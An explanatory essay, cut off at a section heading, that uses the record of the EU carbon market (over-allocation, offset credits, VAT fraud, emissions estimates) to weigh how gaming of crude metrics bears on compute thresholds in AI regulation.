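# Do gamed carbon metrics still cut emissions, and what does that imply for AI compute thresholds?

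## What are carbon metrics and AI compute thresholds, and what does gaming them mean?

A carbon metric is a way of counting greenhouse gas emissions, or cuts in emissions, so that governments can limit them and firms can report or trade them. An AI compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law attaches extra duties to the model or its developer. Governments count tonnes of gas and arithmetic operations because what they care about is harder to observe, namely how much warming a policy prevents and which AI models could do serious damage. Gaming means improving the measured number without improving what it stands for, whether by fraud or within the law.

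### Counting carbon

The basic unit of carbon metrics is the tonne of CO2 equivalent, which expresses the warming effect of any greenhouse gas as an amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane traps roughly 28 times as much heat over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a landfill that leaks ten tonnes of methane has emitted about 280 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Using a century is a convention, and over twenty years the multiplier is closer to 80. Most operators calculate their emissions instead of capturing and weighing the gas. A power plant, for example, records the coal it burns and multiplies by a standard factor, about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of hard coal.

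Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions, issues that number of allowances, each permitting one tonne, and lets firms buy and sell them. Suppose two plants emit 60 tonnes each and receive 50 allowances each. The first plant can cut emissions for €10 a tonne, the second for €40. If the first cuts 20 tonnes and sells its ten spare allowances to the second, total emissions fall from 120 tonnes to 100 at a cost of €200. If each plant had cut ten tonnes itself, the total cost would have been €500. If the government had issued 130 allowances, neither plant would have needed to cut anything, a failure that economists call over-allocation. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, was the largest market of this kind when researchers first assessed it. It covers around 12,000 installations in 31 countries, according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading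 System and its economic and environmental impacts*. Since 2008, its rules have also let firms bank unused allowances for later years.

An offset credit is also measured in tonnes, but it certifies that someone elsewhere avoided or removed one tonne, and the buyer uses it in place of a cut of its own. For example, a landowner promises to leave a forest standing, and the project's developer estimates that without the money the owner would have felled it and released 1,000 tonnes. That estimate is the baseline. Small-scale cutting still releases 200 tonnes, so the project earns 800 credits, and an airline buys them and emits 800 tonnes more than it otherwise could. If the owner really would have felled the trees, total emissions are the same as they would have been without the credits. If the owner never meant to, the forest would have lost only the 200 tonnes anyway, and total emissions are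 800 tonnes higher. The requirement that a reduction would not have happened without the credit is called additionality, and the project fails it in the second case. An inspector can check an allowance against fuel bills, but cannot observe what the owner would have done without the money.

Researchers also need a baseline to judge whether a policy worked, and they usually build it from a comparison group. In difference-in-differences, if regulated plants cut emissions by 15 per cent while similar unregulated plants cut theirs by 5 per cent, researchers attribute the ten-point difference to the policy. The OECD chapter draws its comparison group from plants just below the production capacity at which the EU ETS starts to apply. A researcher's baseline can be wrong, but researchers don't earn carbon credits for setting it too high.

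### Counting computation

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it responds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

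The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. At full rated speed, 10,000 A100s would take a little over five weeks to perform that many. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26, which would take the same chips about a year. Real training runs fall short of rated speed, and newer chips are faster. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would go from the lower threshold to the higher one in about twenty months.

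*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds that value to more regulatory scrutiny. One of its examples from outside AI is the US rule that treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important. According to the report, all thresholds share two weaknesses. They impose a single cutoff although most risks rise continuously, and they have to use what regulators can measure, even where that is only part of the danger.

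The argument for measuring training compute is that more computation has tended to produce more capable models, a regularity that researchers describe with "scaling laws", and that more capable models can do more harm. Both relationships are loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a still more distant one. But compute is convenient to use. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. A company that rents out the chips may also be able to check the figure.

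Like tonnes of carbon, FLOP counts depend on a convention about what to include. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine a model by fine-tuning it. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, the count includes that work and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total and other companies repeat it many times on the same model. They concede that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would. Leaving those refinements out therefore makes the count simpler but a less accurate measure of a model's capabilities.

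### Goodhart's law

The problem with such numbers is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to a paper he gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to target the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation, and each had picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, adds that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

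Goodhart's claim was that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hers is stronger because it drops "tend". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart calling his claim a throwaway line in a speech, and the reposted account attributes it to some limited empirical observation. Neither version settles the most important question for policy, which is whether the goal suffers when the measure stops being a good one.

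Two mathematical papers take up that question. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. For carbon, M might be the cut a firm reports, G the cut it made, and ξ the difference. The paper examines what happens to G in the cases with the highest M. Under a "weak" Goodhart's law, raising M past some point does nothing for the goal, and under a "strong" one it harms the goal. Which law applies depends on how common very large discrepancies are. If they are rare, the highest values of M mostly reflect high G, but if they are more common than very large values of G, the highest values of M mostly reflect ξ.

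Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, add a case they call benign. Suppose G and ξ both follow the bell curve, independently of each other, with variances a and b, and a is the larger. Then among cases where M exceeds some high bar m, the average value of the goal is roughly

E[G | M > m] ≈ (a / (a + b)) × m.

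With a = 4 and b = 1, each extra point on the measure M brings about four-fifths of a point of the goal G. Within that top group, however, the correlation between M and G shrinks towards zero, so M is a poor guide to which high scorers have more G. G still rises, even though M is no longer a good measure in Strathern's sense.

The result shows that a bad measure does not by itself mean the policy failed. It is less clear how far this applies to a carbon market, where some people make money by enlarging ξ. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their settings contain no adversary.

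### Four ways for a number to fail

People tend to group four different failures under Goodhart's law. The simplest is fraud, such as when a plant burns 1,000 tonnes of coal and reports 800, or a developer understates the length of a training run. The remedy for fraud is inspection and punishment, and the rule itself may be sound.

People can game a metric through a lawful loophole without lying. In *Shame and kudos are the spur* (1998), the economist John Kay wrote that if officials count the patients on hospital waiting lists who have waited more than a year, they will find a lot of people waiting eleven months. The AI counterpart is a training run that a developer plans to end just short of 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler think this is less of a worry than it sounds, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. On that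 argument, the evasion still achieves part of the rule's purpose.

Activity can also move outside what a metric covers. This happened with monetary targets, because financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets" that the official definition of money leaves out, according to an explanation quoted in McIntyre (2000). In climate policy this is called leakage. For example, if a cement firm closes a kiln inside the EU ETS and a kiln elsewhere makes the cement, emissions fall in Europe but not worldwide. Leakage can happen without anyone trying to game the metric, as when a foreign competitor with no carbon price wins the customers.

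A measure can also become less useful without anyone gaming it. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers a different class of model over time. Heim and Koessler distinguish this gradual technical progress from circumvention. Bommasani and colleagues describe a related shift, in which developers use a growing share of their compute when a model answers questions rather than when they train it. A count of training compute doesn't include that use, whatever the developers' reasons for it.

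*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws a similar distinction, summarising a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with four mechanisms: the difference between the proxy and the goal is itself important, the relationship between them changes at extremes, the proxy does not cause the goal, or adversaries game the proxy. Only the last requires anyone to misbehave. This matters in practice because auditors can catch a false coal report but can't fix an outdated threshold.

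According to the reposted account of *Goodhart's law*, authorities that set a target want to show that they met it, and may go easy on manipulation that helps them claim success.

### Target, currency, trigger

How much gaming matters depends on what people use the number for. Some numbers are targets that someone has to reach, such as a national pledge to halve emissions. A firm or government that fakes a fifth of the cuts needed to meet its target has still made the other four-fifths, provided those are real. The harm is the missing fifth, plus any complacency the inflated figure causes.

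A currency is a number that people exchange. A false unit does more harm in a currency than in a target because someone uses it to justify real emissions, as when the airline in the forest example emitted 800 tonnes against savings that did not exist. The incentives are also worse. A regulator has some reason to object when a firm exaggerates its progress towards a target, but an inflated offset gives the developer more to sell and the buyer a cheaper credit, while the person who loses has no part in the sale.

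A trigger is a threshold used to select cases for closer examination. It only needs to sort them roughly, because a better examination follows. With a line at 10^25 FLOP, it makes no difference whether a model took 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25, since errors matter only near the line. A harmless model above the line means some paperwork for its developer, but a dangerous model below it escapes examination, which is the more serious error. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that compute thresholds may serve as a first filter for scrutiny and some precautions, but should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A trigger can also become a target if the duties above the line are heavy enough that developers aim to stay below it.

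In the EU ETS, the cap is a target, the allowance is a currency, and the capacity cut-off works much like a trigger, since it decides which plants the rules cover. Because carbon policy has used all three at once, its record is unusually useful for judging two claims about crude numbers in AI law.

One claim is that a flawed metric can still work. The EU ETS seems to support this. The OECD chapter credits the scheme with cutting emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, even though some plants held more allowances than they needed. Similarly, a compute threshold would work if it brought most of the models that deserve examination to a regulator's attention at modest cost, even if it missed some.

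The other claim is that a flawed metric can be worse than none. A worthless offset lets its buyer emit a real tonne of carbon dioxide. A model that falls under a compute threshold may get less scrutiny than it would if no threshold existed, because people assume an unflagged model is safe. Proving this claim requires evidence that someone emitted more, or scrutinized a model less, because of the metric. A list of things the metric missed isn't enough, since they would also have been missed without a metric.

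## How were the rules of the EU carbon market exploited?

Since 2005, firms, governments and criminals have profited from weaknesses in the EU ETS, but much of what they did could not change Europe's carbon dioxide emissions. Under a cap, exploiting the rules raises emissions only if it increases the supply of allowances or other accepted units, or leaves some emissions uncounted.

### Caps set without data, 2005–2007

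In phase 1, a three-year pilot, each government decided how many allowances its own plants would get and gave away nearly all of them. The European cap was the sum of these national decisions. Nobody had verified emissions data for individual plants, so governments relied on the firms' own estimates. The European Commission could not easily challenge them because it also lacked accurate figures for each country's emissions, as the US environmental group EDF (2013) pointed out.

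A firm that added a tonne to its emissions estimate could expect another free allowance, worth up to €30 in early 2006. Governments had little reason to resist, because generous allocations gave their own industries a valuable asset and lowered the carbon price only slightly, across the whole market. Being strict would have put their firms at a disadvantage against those in neighbouring countries.

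The caps totalled 6,542 million tonnes over the three years, and plants emitted 6,093 million, according to Britain's public spending auditor, the NAO (2012). About 7 per cent of the allowances were left unused. Only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the UK emitted more than they had allocated. Some of the surplus may have come from plants cutting emissions, rather than from owners exaggerating how many allowances they needed. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement*, tried to separate the two causes for 2005 and 2006, when emissions were about 3 per cent below allocations.

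Traders had assumed that allowances would be scarce. In late April 2006, figures began to emerge showing that plants in France, Spain and several other countries had emitted much less in 2005 than their allowances covered. The price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Plant-level data followed in mid-May. Plants in the 21 countries with working registries had received 1,829.5 million allowances and emitted 1,785.3 million tonnes of CO2, according to *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007) by EWEA, the wind industry's lobby group.

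That is a gap of only 2.4 per cent, but phase 1 allowances expired at the end of 2007. An allowance would be worth the cost of cutting one more tonne if firms ran short before then, and nothing if they didn't. The price therefore depended on how likely a shortage was, and the data made one look unlikely. By 2007 an allowance cost less than 20 cents, according to Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned*.

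Firms could not save their spare phase 1 allowances because the rules barred them from carrying any into phase 2, which ran from 2008 to 2012. In those years EU countries had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, so a saved allowance would have let a firm emit a tonne that its government then had to account for under the treaty. The ban helped push the price to zero, but it also limited the damage, because some 450 million spare allowances expired without permitting any emissions. Phase 1 was mostly a case of lawful gaming, mixed with honest forecasting errors. Europe missed the cuts that a tighter cap would have forced, but the scheme did not push emissions above what they would have been without it.

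### Charging customers for free allowances

Power companies received most of their allowances free and charged customers for them anyway. This was legal. A company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so it counts the market price as a cost even if the allowance was free. Suppose an allowance costs €20 and a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of electricity. Its owner will run it only if the electricity price covers the €8 of allowances used, on top of other running costs. When gas plants set the market price, every generator then earns €8 more per megawatt-hour. A coal plant that gets all its allowances free and sells five million megawatt-hours a year collects an extra €40 million.

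Economists led by Jos Sijm estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed 60 to 100 per cent of the carbon cost on to wholesale electricity prices. The OECD chapter found that revenue, assets, employment and return on assets all rose at regulated electricity and heat companies, probably because they received free allowances and charged higher prices.

Windfall profits transferred money from electricity customers to shareholders but did not loosen the cap, and higher electricity prices still gave customers a reason to use less power. Governments could have prevented the transfer by selling the allowances instead of giving them away.

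### Tax fraud and theft

Criminals used allowances to commit value added tax (VAT) fraud, which had nothing to do with carbon. Traders paid no VAT when they bought allowances from another EU country, but had to charge it on sales at home. A fraudster could buy €1 million of allowances abroad, sell them at home for €1 million plus €200,000 of VAT, and vanish without handing over the tax. The buyer, who might be honest, reclaimed the €200,000 from the treasury. An accomplice could then export the allowances and start again, which is why investigators call this carousel fraud. Allowances suited this fraud because they could be sent across borders electronically in seconds.

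Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that the fraud had cost treasuries about €5 billion in 18 months and made up as much as 90 per cent of trading in some countries. France and the UK stopped charging VAT on allowances in the summer of 2009. In 2010 the EU let all its members make the buyer account for the tax, so that the seller never holds the money.

Thieves also broke into the registries, the electronic ledgers that record who owns each allowance. Every country ran its own, and some had weak security. In November 2010, thieves took 1.6 million allowances, worth roughly €24 million, from the cement company Holcim's account in Romania. After another theft in the Czech Republic in January 2011, the Commission suspended transfers across the whole system. It later replaced the national registries with a single EU registry.

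The VAT fraud and the theft of allowances were not gaming in the sense of improving the carbon figures. An allowance still covers one tonne of emissions after it has been stolen or resold repeatedly in a VAT carousel. The victims were taxpayers and the firms whose allowances were stolen.

Plants would loosen the cap if they fraudulently under-reported their emissions. Independent verifiers check each plant's annual report, and national authorities then review a share of them. In 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), authorities rejected 14 verified reports from installations for breaking the rules and fined 31 of the system's 8,704 installations for not surrendering enough allowances. These figures include only the violations that authorities found, and Sweden analysed 5 per cent of its reports in detail while several countries analysed all of theirs.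 Some emissions also go uncounted lawfully. For example, plants report zero emissions from burning qualifying biomass, such as wood.

### The surplus after the 2008 recession

The Commission cut the national allocations for phase 2, and this time firms could keep unused allowances for later. During the financial crisis, factories closed or slowed down and needed fewer allowances, but governments had already fixed the supply up to 2012. By the start of phase 3 in January 2013, firms had banked 1.75 billion allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That was more than average annual emissions since then. EDF (2015) put the figure at 2.1 billion, probably because it included phase 3 allowances that governments had sold early.

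The recession part of this surplus arose because the cap had become out of date, not because firms gamed it. A fixed compute threshold becomes out of date in much the same way when training methods improve. The surplus did not let firms exceed the total the cap allowed, but it cancelled out the climate benefit of the slump, because every tonne that an idle steelworks did not emit in 2009 left an allowance that someone could use years later. In the meantime, the surplus kept the price of allowances low.

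### Kyoto credits

Offset credits added to the surplus created by the recession. The Kyoto Protocol let investors earn these credits for emission cuts abroad, mostly in developing countries, and EU law let firms surrender limited numbers of them in place of allowances. Credits were usually cheaper. If an allowance cost €13 and a credit €8, a firm could surrender the credit, sell the allowance and make €5 without changing anything at its plant.

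Firms used about 1.1 billion credits in phase 2 and another 497 million for their emissions from 2013 to 2020, according to the Commission's figures. The phase 2 credits equal more than 60 per cent of the allowances that firms carried into phase 3. Without those credits, and with nothing else changed, firms would have carried over about 650 million allowances. The NAO had seen the risk and calculated that if firms used every credit the rules permitted, phase 2 would allow emissions 7 per cent above their 2005 level.

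The EU excluded credits from nuclear and forestry projects from the start. From May 2013 it also barred credits for destroying two industrial gases, HFC-23 and the nitrous oxide from making adipic acid, because the credits were so profitable that some factories had reason to produce more of the gas. Firms cannot use any international credits for emissions from 2021 onwards.

The credits were a lawful loophole for the firms that bought them, whatever the project developers had done to obtain them. Of the weaknesses described here, this one had the clearest potential to raise global emissions. The credits let European firms emit up to 1.6 billion tonnes more than the caps alone allowed, and only real cuts elsewhere could make up for that.

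### How the EU corrected the rules

From 2013 a single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones, so a government could no longer increase the supply of allowances by allocating them generously to its own firms. The cap fell each year by 1.73 per cent of 2010 emissions, according to *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026). The annual cut is now 4.3 per cent and will be 4.4 per cent from 2028.

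Auctions replaced free allocation for most power generation, which sent the money from higher electricity prices to governments instead of shareholders. In 2024 governments auctioned 593 million general allowances and gave away 497 million. Industry still gets free allowances because governments fear leakage, but a benchmark now determines how many. The benchmark is the average emissions per unit of output at the most efficient 10 per cent of plants making the same product, as SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025* explains. A firm with a dirty plant therefore gets no more free allowances per tonne of steel than a firm with a clean one, and must buy the rest of the allowances it needs.

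None of this removed the surplus that firms had already banked. The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances, and in 2019 started the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts auctions according to a published formula. Each year the Commission calculates the number of allowances in circulation by adding up the allowances and credits supplied since 2008 and subtracting emissions, allowances already in the reserve and a small number of cancellations. If that number exceeds 1,096 million, the EU withholds 24 per cent of it from auction over the following year and places those allowances in the reserve. If the number is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in the excess over 833 million. If it is below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million.

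At the end of 2024, for example, 1,148 million allowances were in circulation, so the reserve took in 24 per cent, or 276 million. A year later, 1,023 million were in circulation, and the intake fell to 190 million. Both formulas give 263 million at the point where one replaces the other, so the intake does not jump there.

Holding allowances back only delays emissions, but since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. It had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to the Commission's statement as republished by Emirates7. That is twice the number of Kyoto credits that firms used. Some of the surplus from the recession and the credits will therefore never permit any emissions. Nobody can say exactly how much of the surplus from each source was cancelled, because allowances are interchangeable and the reserve also took in unsold ones.

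### The rules in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, EU lawmakers were loosening several of these corrections. In April, the Commission had proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve. Parliament and the member states agreed instead to cancel only those above 700 million. Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*, but the member states still had to adopt it formally. By the Commission's figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million allowances at the end of 2026. The old rule would cancel 247 million, while the new rule would cancel none.

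A second provisional deal would give energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free allowances between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. The deal followed complaints from firms and governments that updated benchmarks had cut free allocation too far.

The largest change is the Commission's proposal of 17 July 2026 for the years after 2030. It would slow the annual cut in the cap to 3.7 per cent from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036, and halve the reserve's intake rate to 12 per cent. From 2031, firms would have to invest the value of their free allowances in cutting emissions in Europe. The Commission argues in *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) that the current rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate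 law requires. The German research group Öko-Institut warned in *Out of balance* that the extra supply of allowances could weaken the price signal. The carbon analyst Mark Lewis calculated that plants could keep emitting for nearly a decade longer than under current rules, according to OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*.

Governments have much the same motive to help their own industries as in 2005, but they now have to bargain over one published cap, which can be compared with verified emissions. Environment ministers were due to discuss the disputed net-zero deadline for industry on 11 December, and both legislatures were aiming for a final agreement in early 2027, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները մինչև Սուրբ ծնունդ մոտենում են ածխածնային շուկայի վերափոխմանը* (2026).

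The July proposal would also bring back international credits. From 2036 the EU could buy up to 260 million of them to allow more emissions under the cap, according to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026). That is about a sixth of the number firms used between 2008 and 2020. The Commission says the credits would have to be of high integrity.

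## Did the EU carbon market cut emissions anyway?

Despite its loopholes, the EU ETS cut emissions. By most estimates, plants in the scheme emitted around a tenth less in the years up to 2012 than they would have without it. The cut since then looks larger, but fewer researchers have studied those years and their estimates vary widely.

### The halving of emissions since 2005

The sectors in the scheme emitted about two billion tonnes in 2005 and one billion in 2024, a fall of 50 per cent. Emissions from other sectors, mainly transport, buildings and farming, fell by 17 per cent, according to Bogachev and Venmans. Both totals had been roughly stable before 2005.

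This contrast can't show what the scheme achieved, because steelworks and power stations differ from cars and farms in much more than carbon pricing. Chinese competitors took business from European heavy industry, and factories closed during the 2008 financial crisis. Emissions from these sectors would probably have fallen without any carbon market, and the totals don't show by how much. Comparing European industry with the same industries abroad has a similar problem, because American power companies switched from coal to cheap shale gas, Japan shut down nuclear plants, and New Zealand and several US states ran carbon markets of their own.

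### Comparing plants on either side of the size limit

The EU ETS leaves out small plants. A glassworks, for example, is in the scheme if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day. A glassworks just below that limit sells similar glass in the same country, pays similar fuel prices and went through the same recession, but doesn't need allowances.

Matched difference-in-differences compares each regulated plant with unregulated plants that had similar emissions before the policy. Suppose both groups first emitted 40,000 tonnes per plant, and later the unregulated plants emit 36,000 and the regulated ones 30,000. The method takes 36,000 tonnes as what the regulated plants would have emitted without the scheme, so the estimated cut is 6,000 tonnes per plant, or 17 per cent.

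This reasoning assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy both groups' emissions would have changed in the same proportion. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe what the regulated plants would have emitted without the policy, but they can check whether the two groups' emissions moved together before it began. Bogachev and Venmans found no difference in trend between 2000 and 2005, although few plants had data for those years.

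The comparison also assumes that the policy did not affect the unregulated plants. If a regulated glassworks lost orders to a smaller neighbour, the neighbour's emissions would rise, and the comparison would count emissions that had only moved as a cut. To reduce this risk, Bogachev and Venmans excluded companies that owned both regulated and unregulated plants. They also cite a French study by Geoffrey Barrows and colleagues, who estimated that the scheme changed the emissions of other unregulated firms by less than 1 per cent.

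Bogachev and Venmans use data from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. The Europe-wide pollution register lists carbon dioxide only for plants that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year, and nearly all of those are in the scheme. The four national registers include much smaller plants. After matching, the sample had 1,101 regulated plants and 1,806 unregulated ones. The study compares emissions from 2008 to 2023 with those from 2003 to 2007, so any cuts plants made during the pilot phase are part of the baseline.

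They estimate that the scheme cut emissions by about 12 per cent in phase 2 (2008–2012), 18 per cent in phase 3 (2013–2020) and 41 per cent in the first three years of phase 4 (2021–2023).

The percentages come from a regression with this form:

emissions = exp(plant effect + country-and-year effect + β × regulated)

The plant effect captures whatever is constant about a plant, such as its size. The country-and-year effect captures shocks that hit all plants in a country in the same year. "Regulated" is 1 for plants in the scheme from 2008 onwards and 0 otherwise, so β measures the gap that opened between the two groups. For 2021–2023, β is −0.538. Since exp(−0.538) is 0.584, regulated plants emitted 41.6 per cent less than they would have without the scheme, judging by their matches.

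Turning a percentage into tonnes takes one more step. If E is what plants emitted after a cut of r, they would have emitted E / (1 − r) without it, so the tonnes avoided are

E × r / (1 − r).

Covered plants emitted 1,001 million tonnes in 2024. If the scheme cut their emissions by 41.6%, they would have emitted 1,714 million tonnes without it, so it avoided 713 million. Emissions were higher in 2021–2023, and Bogachev and Venmans estimate that the scheme avoided roughly 800 million tonnes a year in that period. On that basis, they call the EU ETS the most impactful climate policy in the world.

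The working paper's total for 2008–2023, 4,039 million tonnes, does not fit its annual figure. At 800 million tonnes a year, 2021–2023 accounts for 2,400 million, which leaves about 1,640 million for the previous 13 years. But a cut of 18 per cent means 0.22 tonnes avoided for each tonne emitted, and covered emissions were above their 2024 level throughout phase 3, so those eight years alone would give at least 1,750 million. The cause is probably a sign error. The paper defines r as exp(β) − 1, which is negative when emissions fall, and putting a negative r into the formula gives 294 million tonnes for 2024 instead of 713 million. If so, the total is too low by the paper's own method, as is the €400 billion of avoided climate damage calculated from it.

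### How reliable is the 41 per cent?

The tonnage estimate applies a percentage from small plants to the whole scheme. The regulated plants in the matched sample emitted an average of 38,000 tonnes a year, against 140,000 for all the regulated plants in the four registers. Bogachev and Venmans argue that this makes their estimate cautious, because larger plants cut more. The cuts were about 14 and 6 per cent in the two quarters of the sample with the smallest plants, and 29 and 33 per cent in the two with the largest. But even the largest quarter consists mostly of modest factories, so its results may not apply to big power stations, which made the largest contribution to the fall in covered emissions. The estimated cut for power and heat plants over the whole period was only 15 per cent, one of the two smallest among the seven sectors.

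The result also depends heavily on one country. Without the Netherlands, which has 113 regulated plants in the matched sample, the average cut for 2008–2023 falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent, and the margin of error includes zero. More than half the plants in the regression are in the UK, where emissions rose by 3 per cent relative to unregulated plants, a change too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates give more weight to big emitters. When every plant counts equally, the estimated cut is 16 per cent for the UK and 12 per cent for the four countries together. The weighted method is better for estimating the change in total tonnes emitted, but a few large plants can determine its result.

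In Norway, regulated plants' emissions rose by about a quarter relative to their matches. The comparison is poor, because the sample has only 29 regulated plants, which emitted ten times as much on average as the unregulated ones. Carbon taxes may also have contributed to the rise, because by 2015 Norway had largely exempted many companies in the EU ETS from its carbon tax, while most others kept paying it, at around €75 a tonne in 2023.

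Comparison plants in other countries faced similar changes. France began charging firms outside the EU ETS a carbon tax of €7 a tonne in 2014 and raised it to €44.60 by 2018. The Netherlands raised energy taxes on smaller users in 2019. The estimates for later years therefore measure how much more the EU ETS cut emissions than these other policies did, and they understate its effect compared with no policy. Bogachev and Venmans estimate the largest effect in the years when the comparison plants faced the most regulation, so this bias works against the increase they found.

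Missing data are harder to judge. The sample spans 21 years, but the average plant has figures for about 14 of them. If badly run plants are more likely to skip reports, the gaps could distort the comparison. Bogachev and Venmans tested this by deleting a plant's figure for any year in which its matched plant had none. The estimated cut rose to 28 per cent, but only 981 of 2,658 plants remained. The test also doesn't account for plants that left the registers permanently.

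Two events make the market's effect especially hard to estimate for 2021–2023. Britain left the EU ETS at the end of 2020 and started its own carbon market, so any British plants in the phase 4 estimate faced a different price. In 2022 gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. The regression removes the part of that shock that affected all plants in a country equally, but the regulated plants were larger than their matches and may have cut production more. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.152 that implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 21 to 57 per cent.

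A cut of 10 to 20 per cent since 2008 is much easier to defend than the 41 per cent. With a 20 per cent cut, the formula gives 250 million tonnes avoided in 2024, so the scheme would explain about a quarter of the billion-tonne fall since 2005. With a 41.6 per cent cut, it would explain about 70 per cent of the fall.

### Other studies of the same market

The most detailed evidence on how firms responded comes from French manufacturing. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, used confidential government records of the fuel each plant bought to calculate emissions for regulated and unregulated firms before the scheme existed. They estimate that the scheme cut regulated firms' emissions by 14 to 16 per cent between 2005 and 2012. Bogachev and Venmans still quote the 8 to 12 per cent from an earlier draft.

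According to Colmer and colleagues, the cut was already 14 per cent in phase 1, despite the price collapse. This is surprising, but firms could also see the price of contracts for phase 2 allowances, which traded at €15 to €20 through 2006 and 2007. A firm buying a boiler that would last twenty years therefore had reason to expect a carbon price for most of that time. Regulated firms did invest in cleaner equipment, and their output and employment did not fall measurably. If the phase 1 effect is real and was not confined to France, Bogachev and Venmans measure from a baseline that the scheme had already lowered.

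*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) found that the market cut emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012. It covered the same four countries as Bogachev and Venmans and used much the same method, and Venmans worked on both studies, so the studies' agreement about phase 2 adds little independent support. The OECD chapter's estimate of about 10 per cent also comes from this research.

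*The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) provides a more independent check because it compares whole sectors of the economy in 25 countries. It uses generalized synthetic control, which estimates what emissions in the covered sectors would have been without the scheme, based on GDP and emissions in sectors outside it. The model is fitted to reproduce the covered sectors' emissions before the scheme began, then projected forward. Covered emissions after 2008 were 11.5 per cent lower than the projection, with a 95 per cent range of 5.4 to 16.9 per cent. In total, the scheme saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016.

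They also tested false start dates up to five years before or after the real one, and the break in emissions appeared only at the real date. They then applied the method to transport, which the scheme did not cover, and found no fall. The method's weakness is that heavy industry can shrink for reasons that don't affect the rest of the economy. A 2024 study by Francesco Biancalani and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing European industry with industry in seven countries outside Europe. According to Bogachev and Venmans' summary, it found an average cut of 15.4 per cent, which had reached about 35 per cent by 2020. This gives some support for a growing effect, although the seven countries had climate policies and economic shocks of their own.

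Studies of single countries disagree more. Raphael Calel found no effect on emissions in the UK between 2005 and 2012, although regulated firms spent 20 to 30 per cent more on research and development. Jūratė Jaraitė and Corrado Di Maria found no reduction in Lithuania between 2005 and 2010. One study of Germany found a cut of about 20 per cent between 2007 and 2010, but a later one found none. Researchers estimated a 30 per cent cut in Norway in phase 2, which is hard to reconcile with the rise Bogachev and Venmans found there.

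The null results are evidence against a large, uniform effect in the early years, but weaker evidence against an average effect of 10 per cent. This is because cap-and-trade leaves the cuts to whichever firms can make them most cheaply, and those firms may not be in Lithuania or the UK. A small country's sample may also be too small to detect a modest effect.

### Recession, closures and offshoring

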